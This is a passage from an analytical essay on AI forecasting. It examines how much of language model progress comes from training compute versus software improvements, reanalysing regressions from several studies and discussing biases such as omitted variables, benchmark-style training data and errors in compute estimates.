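The slope of 0.79 in the previous section comes from a regression by Mertens and colleagues. It covers more models than the earlier studies but a shorter period, from October 2022 to March 2025:

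log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The score is the result on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, corrected for guessing. The period effect takes one of three values, depending on whether the model was released up to September 2023, from October 2023 to June 2024, or from July 2024 on. The developer effect is a constant for each of ten major developers and each of three groups of smaller ones. The model effect is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain.

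Most of the models are fine-tuned variants of a smaller number of base models. Mertens and colleagues found token counts for 211 base models, which appear in 770 entries on the leaderboard that supplied most of the scores. The dataset therefore contains much less independent information about compute than 809 separately trained models would provide.

Dividing an effect by 0.79 converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. The period effect for the last period is +0.69 relative to the first, so shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79) = 7.5. The middles of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so this is a doubling about every 7 months, slightly faster than the trend in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Mertens and colleagues therefore do not rely on a low estimate of software progress when they conclude that compute dominates at the frontier.

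Efficiency also varied widely between developers and between models. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. Even after adjusting for period and developer, a major developer's model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to perform as well as one at the 90th percentile.

### Shares of variance and shares of a score

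Compute explains 32% of the variance in scores across the 809 models, and 47% remains unexplained. Variance measures how models differ from one another, and most differences in this dataset are between large and small models of the same period, so the 32% is not compute's share of progress. If all 809 models had come out on the same day, release date would explain none of the variance, no matter how much software had improved in the years before.

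The finding that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of frontier performance comes from a different calculation. Mertens and colleagues took the best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For each model, they added up the estimated effects of compute, period, developer and model, then divided the compute effect by the total. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

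These are shares of the level of a score, and they depend on where one starts counting compute. The published coefficients reproduce them if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP. A different starting point changes the regression's constant, which the shares leave out, but not its predictions.

| Compute counted from | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP | 93% | 95% |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 77% | 88% |
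| 10²¹ FLOP | 62% | 84% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 34% | 78% |

No property of language models makes one of these rows correct. The same problem arises with Celsius temperatures, where 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The increase in compute's share from the first model to the second also depends on the row, since it is 2 percentage points in the first row and 44 in the last.

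### From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5

Changes don't have this problem, because subtraction cancels out the starting point. An appendix by Mertens and colleagues breaks down the change between the same two models, from a score of 30.2% to 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 log-odds. The middle column below gives their breakdown, and the right-hand column applies the coefficients they estimated from 61 large models by major developers.

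| Component | All 809 models (slope 0.79) | Large models of major developers (slope 0.47) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Model effects | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The middle column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding. In the main regression, compute contributes more than the whole gain. Compute rose by 3.7 orders of magnitude, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP, so its contribution is 3.7 × 0.79 = 2.9. The negative model effect offsets the excess. It is negative because Llama 2 70B scored better than the regression predicts for a Meta model of its size and date, and GPT-4.5 scored worse than it predicts for an OpenAI model.

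Mertens and colleagues interpret the −1.3 as a difference in efficiency. It could also mean that the slope is too steep for large models. The regression would then overstate compute's contribution between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and the model effect would be too negative by the same amount. The separate regressions are consistent with this explanation. Among major developers, the slope is 1.10 for models with below-median compute and 0.47 for those above. With the lower slope, compute accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5 log-odds, or about two-thirds, and the model effect shrinks by half.

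The lower slope also raises the estimate of software progress from a factor of 7.5 to about 51. Dividing the shared progress of 0.80 log-odds by a slope of 0.47 gives 1.7 orders of magnitude.

But it isn't clear that 0.47 is the better slope. It was estimated from few models, and many of the largest have uncertain compute figures, which tends to flatten a slope. The main estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error of 0.19 gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 1.17, so compute's contribution could be anywhere from +1.5 to +4.3.

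OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute. For such models, Mertens and colleagues took estimated parameter and token counts from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they acknowledge that these are very uncertain. If GPT-4.5 had used a tenth of the compute they assume, 0.8 log-odds would move from the compute term to the model effect, given the same slope.

They therefore repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. The best recent model is then DeepSeek V3, which scored 73.2%, or 1.8 log-odds above Llama 2 70B. (Their table lists the total as +2.5, which doesn't match the scores.) Compute contributes +1.5, still most of the gain. But the compute figure for DeepSeek V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, matches a count of all 671 billion of its parameters, and only about 37 billion are active because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Counting only the active parameters gives about 10^24.5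 FLOP, which at the same slope reduces compute's contribution to about +0.5. A full correction would require recalculating compute for every mixture-of-experts model in the dataset, which might also change the slope.

The choice of starting model matters at least as much. Llama 2 70B was the best model of the first period in this dataset, but OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. Compute rose almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, but it would have risen only about 15-fold in 20 months at the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models. If that smaller rise is combined with the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress, compute accounts for 1.16 of 2.04 orders of magnitude, or 57%, almost exactly the trend figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. With the slope of 0.47 and the 51-fold gain, compute's share is about 40%.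 Both shares leave out any improvement that only the leading developers made.

So the main regression can attribute 57% of the gain to compute or more than 100% of it, depending on the figure used for compute growth. The same coefficients can even make compute's contribution negative: between Flan UL2 and Minitron 4B, the two small models from the previous section, compute contributed −1.4 log-odds, shared progress +0.7 and the developer +0.8. The first comparison helps explain how the highest scores in this dataset rose, and the second how a modest score came to require less compute. The trend calculation is more informative than either about how the field advanced over these two years. The next section examines estimates based on model families, which divide the credit differently again.

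The regression assumes that better software adds the same amount to the log-odds of large and small models. Mertens and colleagues tested this by letting the slope differ between periods. It was 0.64 in the first period and 0.80 in the last. The difference was not statistically significant, but its standard error was 0.19, so the true change could easily be substantial. They also left out ten reasoning models, which do much of their computing while answering questions. With them included, frontier progress depended less on scale, although compute was still the largest factor.

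### Where better data ends up

None of these regressions has a variable for data quality, so its effect has to appear in other terms. Improvement that all developers share at about the same rate becomes part of the period effect, while one developer's consistent advantage in data becomes part of its developer effect. Mertens and colleagues list high-quality datasets and the teacher models used in distillation among the possible sources of a developer's advantage. Because the developer effect is fixed for the whole period, the gain from improving data faster than other developers will appear in the model effects. If that developer is also increasing its compute, some of the gain will end up in the compute slope through omitted-variable bias.

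Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* how much of a date effect can come from data. They regressed the accuracy of 56 base models on compute and a single date variable, whether the model was trained before or after November 2023. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a regression like that of Mertens and colleagues, this gap would count as shared algorithmic progress.

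Around that time, developers began to include question-and-answer material in their training text and to choose the mix of sources by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that these changes caused the gap between newer and older models. They therefore fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task-related examples, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and tested them again. The gap fell to half a percentage point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant.

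The practice removed the difference between old and new models without making all models look alike. Models with more compute still scored higher afterwards, and compute and date together explained the scores even better than before, with R-squared rising from 0.94 to 0.99 on MMLU.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the gap between newer and older models deliberately. They fine-tuned only some of the older models, which then led the rest by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' real lead. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage in the usual format, where the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU, a large gap appeared. This makes it unlikely that the newer models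 had simply memorised the test questions.

These results may explain why all the shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found came between their first and second periods, around October 2023. Their period effects are +0.70 for the middle period and +0.69 for the last. Zhang and colleagues, using overlapping data, also found little change after that. Their curves stayed stable on four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro from mid-2024 to March 2025. The rise they found in mathematics came mainly from models with a lot of compute, and a date term that is the same for every model can't represent that pattern.

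The single jump in late 2023 coincides with the time when developers started training on material that resembles the tests, and it is hard to explain by a steady flow of better algorithms. If that training caused the jump, part of the 7.5-fold gain reflects familiarity with multiple-choice questions like those in MMLU-Pro, and a regression on tests that developers had not prepared for would show less shared progress.

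## How large is the overstatement for recent language models?

The most direct check on the bias is to compare the compute slope among models that share a training recipe with the slope along the frontier over time. For recent language models, figures from Ho and colleagues imply that the frontier slope is about 2.2 times too steep. The plausible range is wide, from 1.5 to 3.6 times, mostly because estimates of software progress differ.

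### Slopes within the LLaMA families

Ho and colleagues relate a model's position on their capability index to its training compute with

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute when the recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. They fitted k separately within each of the three LLaMA families, where b should be constant, and got an average of 0.168. The logarithm is natural, so capability rises by 0.168 index units each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), the same slope as the 0.39 units per tenfold increase in the first section.

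They used k to calculate b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 units a year at the frontier. For capability to stay the same, k · ln(compute) must fall by the same amount, so the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

Ho and colleagues don't calculate the bias of a compute-only slope, but one can derive it from their figures. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Software supplied 0.297 units of this, which leaves about 0.253 for compute. Given the slope within a family, k = 0.168, ln(compute) must have risen by 0.253/0.168 = 1.51 a year, or 4.5-fold annual growth in compute. Regressing capability on compute alone would attribute all 0.55 units to this growth, giving a slope of 0.55/1.51 = 0.37, about 2.2 times the slope within a family.

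The two growth figures come from slightly different sets of models. The 0.55 covers every model that set a record on the index, while the 0.297 covers only frontier models that have a compute estimate and are not known to be distilled from larger ones. Subtracting one from the other could therefore have given a meaningless result, but the implied compute growth of 4.5 times a year is reassuringly between the 4.2 and 5 that Epoch AI measured directly. With 5 instead of 4.5, the overstatement would be 2.1.

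The uncertainty in k matters more. The last column below shows the same calculation for each family's own estimate, with compute growing by a factor of 4.5 each year.

| Family | k | Software gain (units a year) | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) | Implied overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) | 2.1 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) | 1.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) | 3.0 |
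| Average | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× | 2.2 |

If compute contributes less to the same progress, software must account for more of it, so the flat slope of LLaMA 3.1 implies a very high rate of software progress. Ho and colleagues trust this family least but found no good reason to exclude it. Distillation could have explained the flat slope, but they know of no smaller LLaMA 3.1 models that were distilled. When they allowed distilled models back into the dataset, they added a fourth family, Qwen 2.5, with a slope of 0.15. The average hardly changed, and the compute needed fell by a factor of about 5 each year.

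### What happens without the families

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues ran the biased regression, fitting a single slope across all models with a compute estimate. They got 0.22, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.24. That is only 1.3 times the average slope within model families, and barely above the slope for LLaMA 2.

The factor is 1.3 for the full dataset, rather than the 2.2 that applies along the frontier, because the dataset's small models weaken the link between compute and software. If models released at the same time had equally good recipes, the two factors would be consistent with release date accounting for about a quarter of the variance in compute (0.31/1.17, from the formula for λ). But k is too uncertain for this to be more than a plausibility check.

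Even the smaller bias has a large effect on estimates of software progress. With a slope of 0.22, the estimated yearly reduction in the compute needed for frontier capabilities shrinks from a factor of 6 to a factor of 2.7.

Adding release date to the regression moves the estimate in the opposite direction. Capability then rises by 0.37 units a year at fixed compute, and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 20-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40. Together, these rates imply k ≈ 0.12. The same dataset thus yields slopes of 0.12, 0.17 and 0.22, depending on how the analyst separates the effect of compute from that of time.

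Ho and colleagues also tried to avoid estimating a slope. They took models within a narrow band of capability and tracked the least compute that any of them had used. The yearly reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. They then took models with nearly equal compute and tracked the best capability, which rose by a median of 0.4 units a year. At k = 0.168, this rise is equivalent to an 11-fold yearly fall in compute, close to the first median. However, no band contained more than 12 models, and the researchers consider these figures less reliable than their main estimate.

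### When families differ in slope as well as height

The calculation so far assumes that better software raises b and leaves k alone. Ruan and colleagues drop this assumption. In their observational scaling laws, each family f has its own line:

capability = θ_f · log₁₀(compute) + ν_f

The slope θ_f measures how efficiently a family turns additional compute into capability, and ν_f sets the height of the line. The main measure of capability is a weighted average of scores on eight benchmarks. The slopes differ widely between families. Meta's OPT gains 0.13 per tenfold increase in compute, BLOOM and Pythia 0.17, LLaMA 0.38 and Llama 2 0.52.

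When slopes differ this much, the amount of compute that a software improvement is equivalent to depends on which line is used to convert it. At 10²³ FLOP, the fitted lines put OPT at −0.15 and Llama 2 at 0.12. Llama 2 would need only about 3 × 10²² FLOP to match OPT, which is 3.3 times less, but OPT would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match Llama 2, which is 120 times as much. Both figures rely on extending a line beyond the models it was fitted to. Ruan and colleagues use Llama 2's line, expressing every model's capability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

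The size of the overstatement also depends on which model family is being scaled. A line from an OPT model at 10²² FLOP to Llama 2 70B has a slope of about 0.46 per tenfold increase in compute, which is 3.5 times OPT's own slope but slightly below Llama 2's. A compute-only regression on these two points would therefore greatly overstate the gain from scaling up OPT but predict the gain from scaling up Llama 2 fairly well.

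Some of the difference in slopes is probably an artefact. The capability measure averages raw scores instead of log-odds, and raw scores rise slowly near the level of guessing, whatever the recipe. Families such as OPT and BLOOM consist mostly of weak models that score near that level on benchmarks like MMLU. The index of Ho and colleagues allows for the S-shape of benchmark scores, and its slopes vary less, from 0.12 to 0.20. Its newest LLaMA family also has the flattest slope, so the two studies give no clear evidence that newer recipes benefit more from scale. A factor of 2.2 is best read as an average over the recipes of 2023 to 2025.

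### How fast software improves

Researchers disagree far more about the rate of software progress than about the growth of compute. The lowest widely used estimate is a factor of about 3 per year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found a halving time of 8.4 months for pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text), or a factor of 2.7 per year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated a factor of about 3 in their study of time horizons, with an interval of 2 to 40.

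*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds two similar figures for the yearly gain from better algorithms. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that it was about 4 times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that the second figure comes from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. Cheaper hardware accounts for about 1.3 times a year, and better algorithms account for about 3 times for open models. But this price reflects the cost of running a model, which can fall quickly while the cost of training stays the same, or the reverse, so the agreement is weak evidence.

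Other publications reuse the older numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts software improvement at 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions an estimate of 6 but uses 3 to be conservative. It multiplies this by 1.5 for better hardware and 2.5 for growing investment, and rounds the result to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. A low rate of software improvement is a cautious choice for forecasting how fast AI will advance, but it makes compute's role look larger. On these figures, compute's share of progress is 55% if software improves threefold a year and 42% if it improves sixfold.

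Anson Ho, who was lead author on both *Algorithmic progress in language models* and the study of the LLaMA families, now thinks the rate is higher than either found. In the Gradient Updates essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This includes progress in post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. Earlier estimates largely missed this progress because developers publish little about how much compute post-training uses. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and reports that the published intervals run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The same essay gets a lower rate, 2 to 5 times a year, by comparing two OpenAI models. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU.

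The table shows the overstatement each of these rates implies, assuming compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year. The overstatement is 1 + ln(software growth)/ln(4.5), and compute's share of frontier progress is the reciprocal of that.

| Software progress per year | Overstatement of the compute slope | Compute's share | Who holds roughly this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5 | 68% | Lower end of Anson Ho's interval |
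| 3× | 1.7 | 58% | *Algorithmic progress in language models*; Whitfill and colleagues |
| 6× | 2.2 | 46% | Ho and colleagues |
| 10× | 2.5 | 40% | Anson Ho's best guess |
| 50× | 3.6 | 28% | Upper end of Anson Ho's interval |

The overstatement grows slowly with the rate of software progress because it depends on the logarithm of that rate. Raising the rate from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, a 25-fold increase, multiplies the overstatement by only about 2.5. Nobody knows whether software improves 3-fold or 10-fold a year, but the frontier slope is at least 70% too steep in either case.

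The rate could be much lower if we count only improvements that help equally at every scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that algorithms became 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from scale-dependent changes. The remaining factor of 2.6 is less than 10% a year, which would reduce the overstatement to 1.06. But frontier models also benefited from the scale-dependent changes, so a compute-only slope includes the effect of those changes too.

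### Catching up and moving the frontier

The highest published rates measure a different quantity, which is how fast the minimum compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated that it fell 16 to 60 times a year from 2023 to 2025. Scher set thresholds five points apart on an average of ten benchmarks from the company Artificial Analysis. For each threshold, Scher identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median slope was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was close to 60. After considering other studies, Scher settled on 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

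Catch-up progress is the rate at which developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Frontier progress is the contribution of better software to the most capable models. Catching up is easier in some ways, since later developers know the capability is possible and can train on the outputs of the first model to reach it.

A catch-up rate also depends heavily on the model that reaches a capability first. If its developer used compute wastefully, the next model to match it looks like a breakthrough. Ho and colleagues give an extreme case. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Anyone who treated this as a trend would conclude that software improves by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, each year.

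One critic similarly objected that Scher's estimate rested mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient recipes with huge amounts of compute. When Scher repeated the analysis without these two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause. But the critic's other objection still stands. Slopes at individual thresholds ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, which suggests that the method is very sensitive to which models are in the data.

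In the dataset of Mertens and colleagues, the two kinds of progress differ widely. Shared progress was 7.5-fold over about 20 months, or 3.3-fold a year. The least compute that any major developer needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in at most 26 months (January 2023 to March 2025), or at least 6-fold a year. With smaller developers included, it fell 8,000-fold over the same period, or at least 60-fold a year. The last two rates are higher partly because a minimum over hundreds of models selects the most efficient recipes, along with any models that were lucky on the test or whose compute is understated in the data.

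A slope fitted to compute alone along the frontier includes the effect of software improvements in frontier models, so the frontier rate is the right one for the table above. Scher's estimate of 60 times a year would give an overstatement factor of 3.7, but it is a catch-up rate, which describes later models that matched the frontier with much less compute. The catch-up rate is more useful for regulation. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year, examines how soon a developer could train a dangerous model below a legal compute threshold or on a small, unmonitored cluster. That depends on the least compute anyone would need to train such a model.

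### Why Mertens and colleagues give compute a larger share

At 6 times a year, compute accounts for 46% of frontier progress, whereas Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to it. As the previous section explained, their figure is a share of a score's level, but a large gap remains for changes in the score.

The gap comes mostly from the choice of endpoints, with little due to a disagreement about software. The estimates share a rate of software progress of 3.3 times a year, which corresponds to an overstatement by a factor of 1.8 and a compute share of about 56%. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, compute rose 5,000-fold and software progress was 7.5-fold, so compute accounts for 3.7 of the 4.6 orders of magnitude, or 81%.

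The third-party estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5, on which the 5,000-fold rise depends, is probably much too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If training achieved 35% of an H100's maximum of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it used between 1 and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the third-party figure or less. Other evidence also suggests that the figure is too high. The first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, released in the same month as GPT-4.5, February 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips.

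If GPT-4.5 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute rose about 400-fold and its share falls modestly, from 81% to 75%. Most of the remaining difference from the trend comes from comparing a mid-sized open model with one of the largest models anyone had trained.

Compute estimates for closed models can also distort a regression. Epoch AI inferred its figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from the model's benchmark scores. Using this figure to study how scores depend on compute would be circular, and the model would lie close to the expected line whatever its true compute. Epoch AI based its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on remarks about the cost of training, and the plausible range spans nearly a factor of ten.

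The choice of benchmark makes a smaller difference. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, and estimated shared progress at 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Over the same 20 months, that would be about 4.2 times a year, and the overstatement would be 2.0 instead of 1.8. Compute's share of the top model's score went from 75% in the first period to 73% in the last, whereas on MMLU-Pro it had increased.

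Reasoning models probably account for more of the disagreement. Mertens and colleagues left them out, while Ho and colleagues included them, and every model that advanced the frontier of their index after October 2024 was a reasoning model. When Ho and colleagues allowed one change in the trend's slope, the best fit placed it in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 afterwards. In more recent data from Epoch AI, its rescaled version of the index has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason.

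If compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout and k stayed at 0.168, compute supplied 0.25 units a year in both periods. Software would then have improved about 1.8-fold a year before the bend and about 13-fold a year after it, making the compute-only slope 1.4 times too steep in the first period and 2.7 times too steep in the second. The factor of 2.2 would therefore be an average over two different periods, and a study that excluded reasoning models should find a larger role for compute, as Mertens and colleagues did.

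This split is uncertain. The method that found the bend also found accelerations in 38% of simulated datasets that had none. The value of k comes entirely from LLaMA models, which do not reason at length. Reasoning models also use much more compute when they answer questions, and the calculation counts any gain from that extra compute as software.

OpenAI's GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5 even though it used less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5, released about six months after GPT-4.5, scored 0.56 units higher on the index of Ho and colleagues, which is a year's progress at the average rate. At k = 0.168, OpenAI would have had to train GPT-4.5 with about 28 times as much compute to get the same gain from compute alone.

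## When does the omission understate the role of compute?

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute, and a dataset full of such pairs would make compute look less useful than it is. Random errors in the compute figures have the same effect, and so can figures that omit part of a model's compute. These effects all counter the upward bias described so far. Regressions that include release date are the most likely to understate compute's role, because the date term has already removed most of that upward bias.

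### When better recipes go into smaller models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that everyone who trains a model on a given date has equally good software. Whitfill objects that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in the same year, or xAI having better ones than academic groups.

Whitfill's alternative gives each developer a hidden advantage or disadvantage. To keep the algebra short, it treats the model as so large that only the number of training tokens D limits it, and sets the irreducible loss to zero. The loss L is then

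ln L = constant − β ln D − bt − βε

Here β is the benefit of more data, b is the yearly benefit of better software, and t is the date. The term ε measures how much better a developer's software is than the average for its date, as the logarithm of an equivalent increase in data. The true rate of software progress is r = b/β. Nobody observes ε, so the regression leaves it out.

If the developers with the most data have worse software than their rivals, models trained on more data will do only slightly better than others from the same date, and the regression will show only a small effect of data. As in the formula already given for compute, the estimated exponent approaches β(1 + x), where x is the covariance of ln D and ε divided by the variance of ln D that remains after controlling for date.

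The date term has to make up the difference. If ln D grows by g a year, ln L falls by β(r + g) a year, and the fitted equation must reproduce that fall. The measured rate of software progress is therefore

r′ = (r + g)/(1 + x) − g

Whitfill's theorem gives the sign of the error in r′. If datasets grew, more data helps, software improved and x is greater than −1, then r′ is too low when x is positive and too high when x is negative. This follows from the formula because r + g and 1 + x are both positive. At x = −1, the estimated exponent is zero and the measured rate has no meaning.

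Whitfill doesn't claim to know the sign of x. It would be positive if the companies with the largest datasets also have the best algorithms, which is plausible because good data engineering and good algorithms tend to go together, and negative if better algorithms reduce the need for scale. Suppose Anthropic could release a better model with a modest dataset than xAI could with a massive one. If Anthropic cared only about having the leading model, it would have no reason to use more data. Few leading developers seem to limit scale this way, given that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, but a weaker version of the effect would be enough to bias a regression.

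To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran simulations with the actual dataset sizes and dates from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Whitfill set the true rate of software progress at 45% a year (in logarithmic terms) and varied the correlation between ln D and ε from −1 to 1, with 1,000 simulations at each value. The regression estimated progress of only 16.5% a year at a correlation of +0.5, and 93% at −0.5. Putting these results into the formula gives g ≈ 0.95 and x ≈ ±0.25, so an error of about 25% in the data exponent was enough to cut the estimated rate by almost two-thirds or double it. Whitfill warns that the exact numbers depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

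### How strong the selection would have to be

Let μ be the difference in software, in orders of magnitude, that goes with a tenfold difference in compute among models released at the same time. With release date in the regression, the compute slope is k(1 + μ). This is below the true value, k, when μ is negative, meaning that models trained with more compute tend to have worse software than others released at the same time.

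In a compute-only regression, negative selection must first cancel the upward bias from the common trend. If release date accounts for a share p of the variance in compute, and compute and software grow at the rates in the earlier example, then

λ = 0.83p + μ(1 − p)

With p = 30%, λ is negative only if μ is below −0.36. A model with ten times the compute of its contemporaries would need a recipe at least 2.3 times less efficient than theirs, which is conceivable. With p = 90%, as in a dataset that follows the frontier closely, its recipe would have to be about 30 million times less efficient. Selection can therefore reverse the bias in a broad dataset but not along the frontier.

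There is some weak evidence of negative selection. Mertens and colleagues compared each developer's efficiency with the size of its models. A developer with models ten times larger had an efficiency multiple 6.6 points lower, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. For comparison, DeepSeek's multiple is 2.3 and Microsoft's is 60.5. They suggest that developers can experiment and optimise more often at small scales. Their slope for compute is partly protected from this bias because the regression has a constant for each developer, which absorbs any lasting advantage. The slope would still be too low if a developer's larger models had worse recipes than its smaller ones.

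### The ninefold gap

Controlled experiments should reveal the size of the selection effect because they keep the recipe fixed. Whitfill puts the experimental data exponent at about 0.37. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated it at 0.040 from historical data, with a 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.062. The rate of software progress is b/β, where β is the data exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the measured rate nine times too high. If the same correction applied to all of effective compute, software would take more than six years to double it, instead of 8.4 months, and compute's share of the trend would rise from 58% to 93%.

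Whitfill presents this as a first-pass argument, and it has weaknesses. The figure of 0.37 comes from a later reanalysis of Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues' own estimate was 0.28, which would make the gap sevenfold. The calculation also keeps b fixed, although selection would bias b as well. Correcting both coefficients with the formula for r′ gives a negative true rate of software progress unless datasets grew by less than about 12% a year. They grew much faster than that, so selection alone can't explain the gap.

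*Algorithmic progress in language models* had already offered a different explanation for the discrepancy. About 80% of its models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over most of that range, the scaling laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann have similar slopes, so a small exponent is hard to distinguish from a large one in these data.

The study also considered whether leaving out the irreducible loss had lowered its exponents, but gave this explanation little weight because including the term produced similar exponents. However, the study couldn't estimate the irreducible loss reliably, which weakens this check. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.28 applies only to the part of the loss that more data can remove. For a model with 500 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, his formula implies that 1% more data lowers the total loss by only about 0.07%. A formula with no irreducible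 term would therefore need a much smaller exponent to fit the same results, even without any selection.

Anson Ho, the lead author, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in the Gradient Updates essay for Epoch AI, and accepted that software progress might be as much as nine times slower than the study found. Ho's best guess is still 10 times a year, partly because several methods point to rapid progress. For example, in the study of time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues estimated the compute slope within model families, where hidden differences between developers can't bias it, and still found progress of about 3.5 times a year. The interval around that estimate is wide, but a ninefold overstatement now looks unlikely.

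### Random errors in measured compute

Suppose an analyst records c + m instead of the true log compute c, where m is a random error unrelated to compute, software or capability. The error adds nothing to the covariance between recorded compute and capability, but it adds Var(m) to the variance of recorded compute. The compute-only slope becomes

slope = k(1 + λ) · Var(c)/(Var(c) + Var(m))

The last factor is always below 1, so random error shrinks the estimated slope, however large the sample. The models with the highest recorded compute include many whose compute the analyst has overestimated, and these score lower than their recorded compute would suggest. The opposite happens at the low end, so the fitted line is too flat.

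The slope falls below k if Var(m) is greater than λVar(c). If Var(c) is 1, meaning that models typically differ by an order of magnitude in compute, typical errors of a factor of 3 would cancel the upward bias in a broad dataset with λ = 0.25. With λ = 0.83, the errors would have to be about a factor of 8.

Adding release date makes the shrinkage worse. The date predicts part of the real variation in compute but none of the error, so the regression has to estimate the slope from a smaller amount of real variation and the same amount of noise:

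B = k · V/(V + Var(m))

where V is the variance of c left after date. The table shows the slope as a percentage of its value with perfect data. The two error sizes are roughly what one gets if 90% of errors fall within the margins that Epoch AI gives for its "confident" and "speculative" compute figures.

| Regression | Typical error of a factor of 2 | Typical error of a factor of 8 |
|---|---|---|
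| Compute only | 92% | 55% |
| Date included, explaining 30% of the variance in compute | 89% | 46% |
| Date included, explaining 90% of the variance in compute | 53% | 11% |

This can make estimates of software progress much too high. In the earlier example, software improves 3.2-fold a year. If compute figures are typically off by a factor of 2, the regression gives an estimate of 4.4-fold when release date explains 30% of the variance in compute, and 31-fold when it explains 90%. Estimating software progress from frontier models with release date in the regression therefore requires very accurate compute figures, which leading developers often don't publish.

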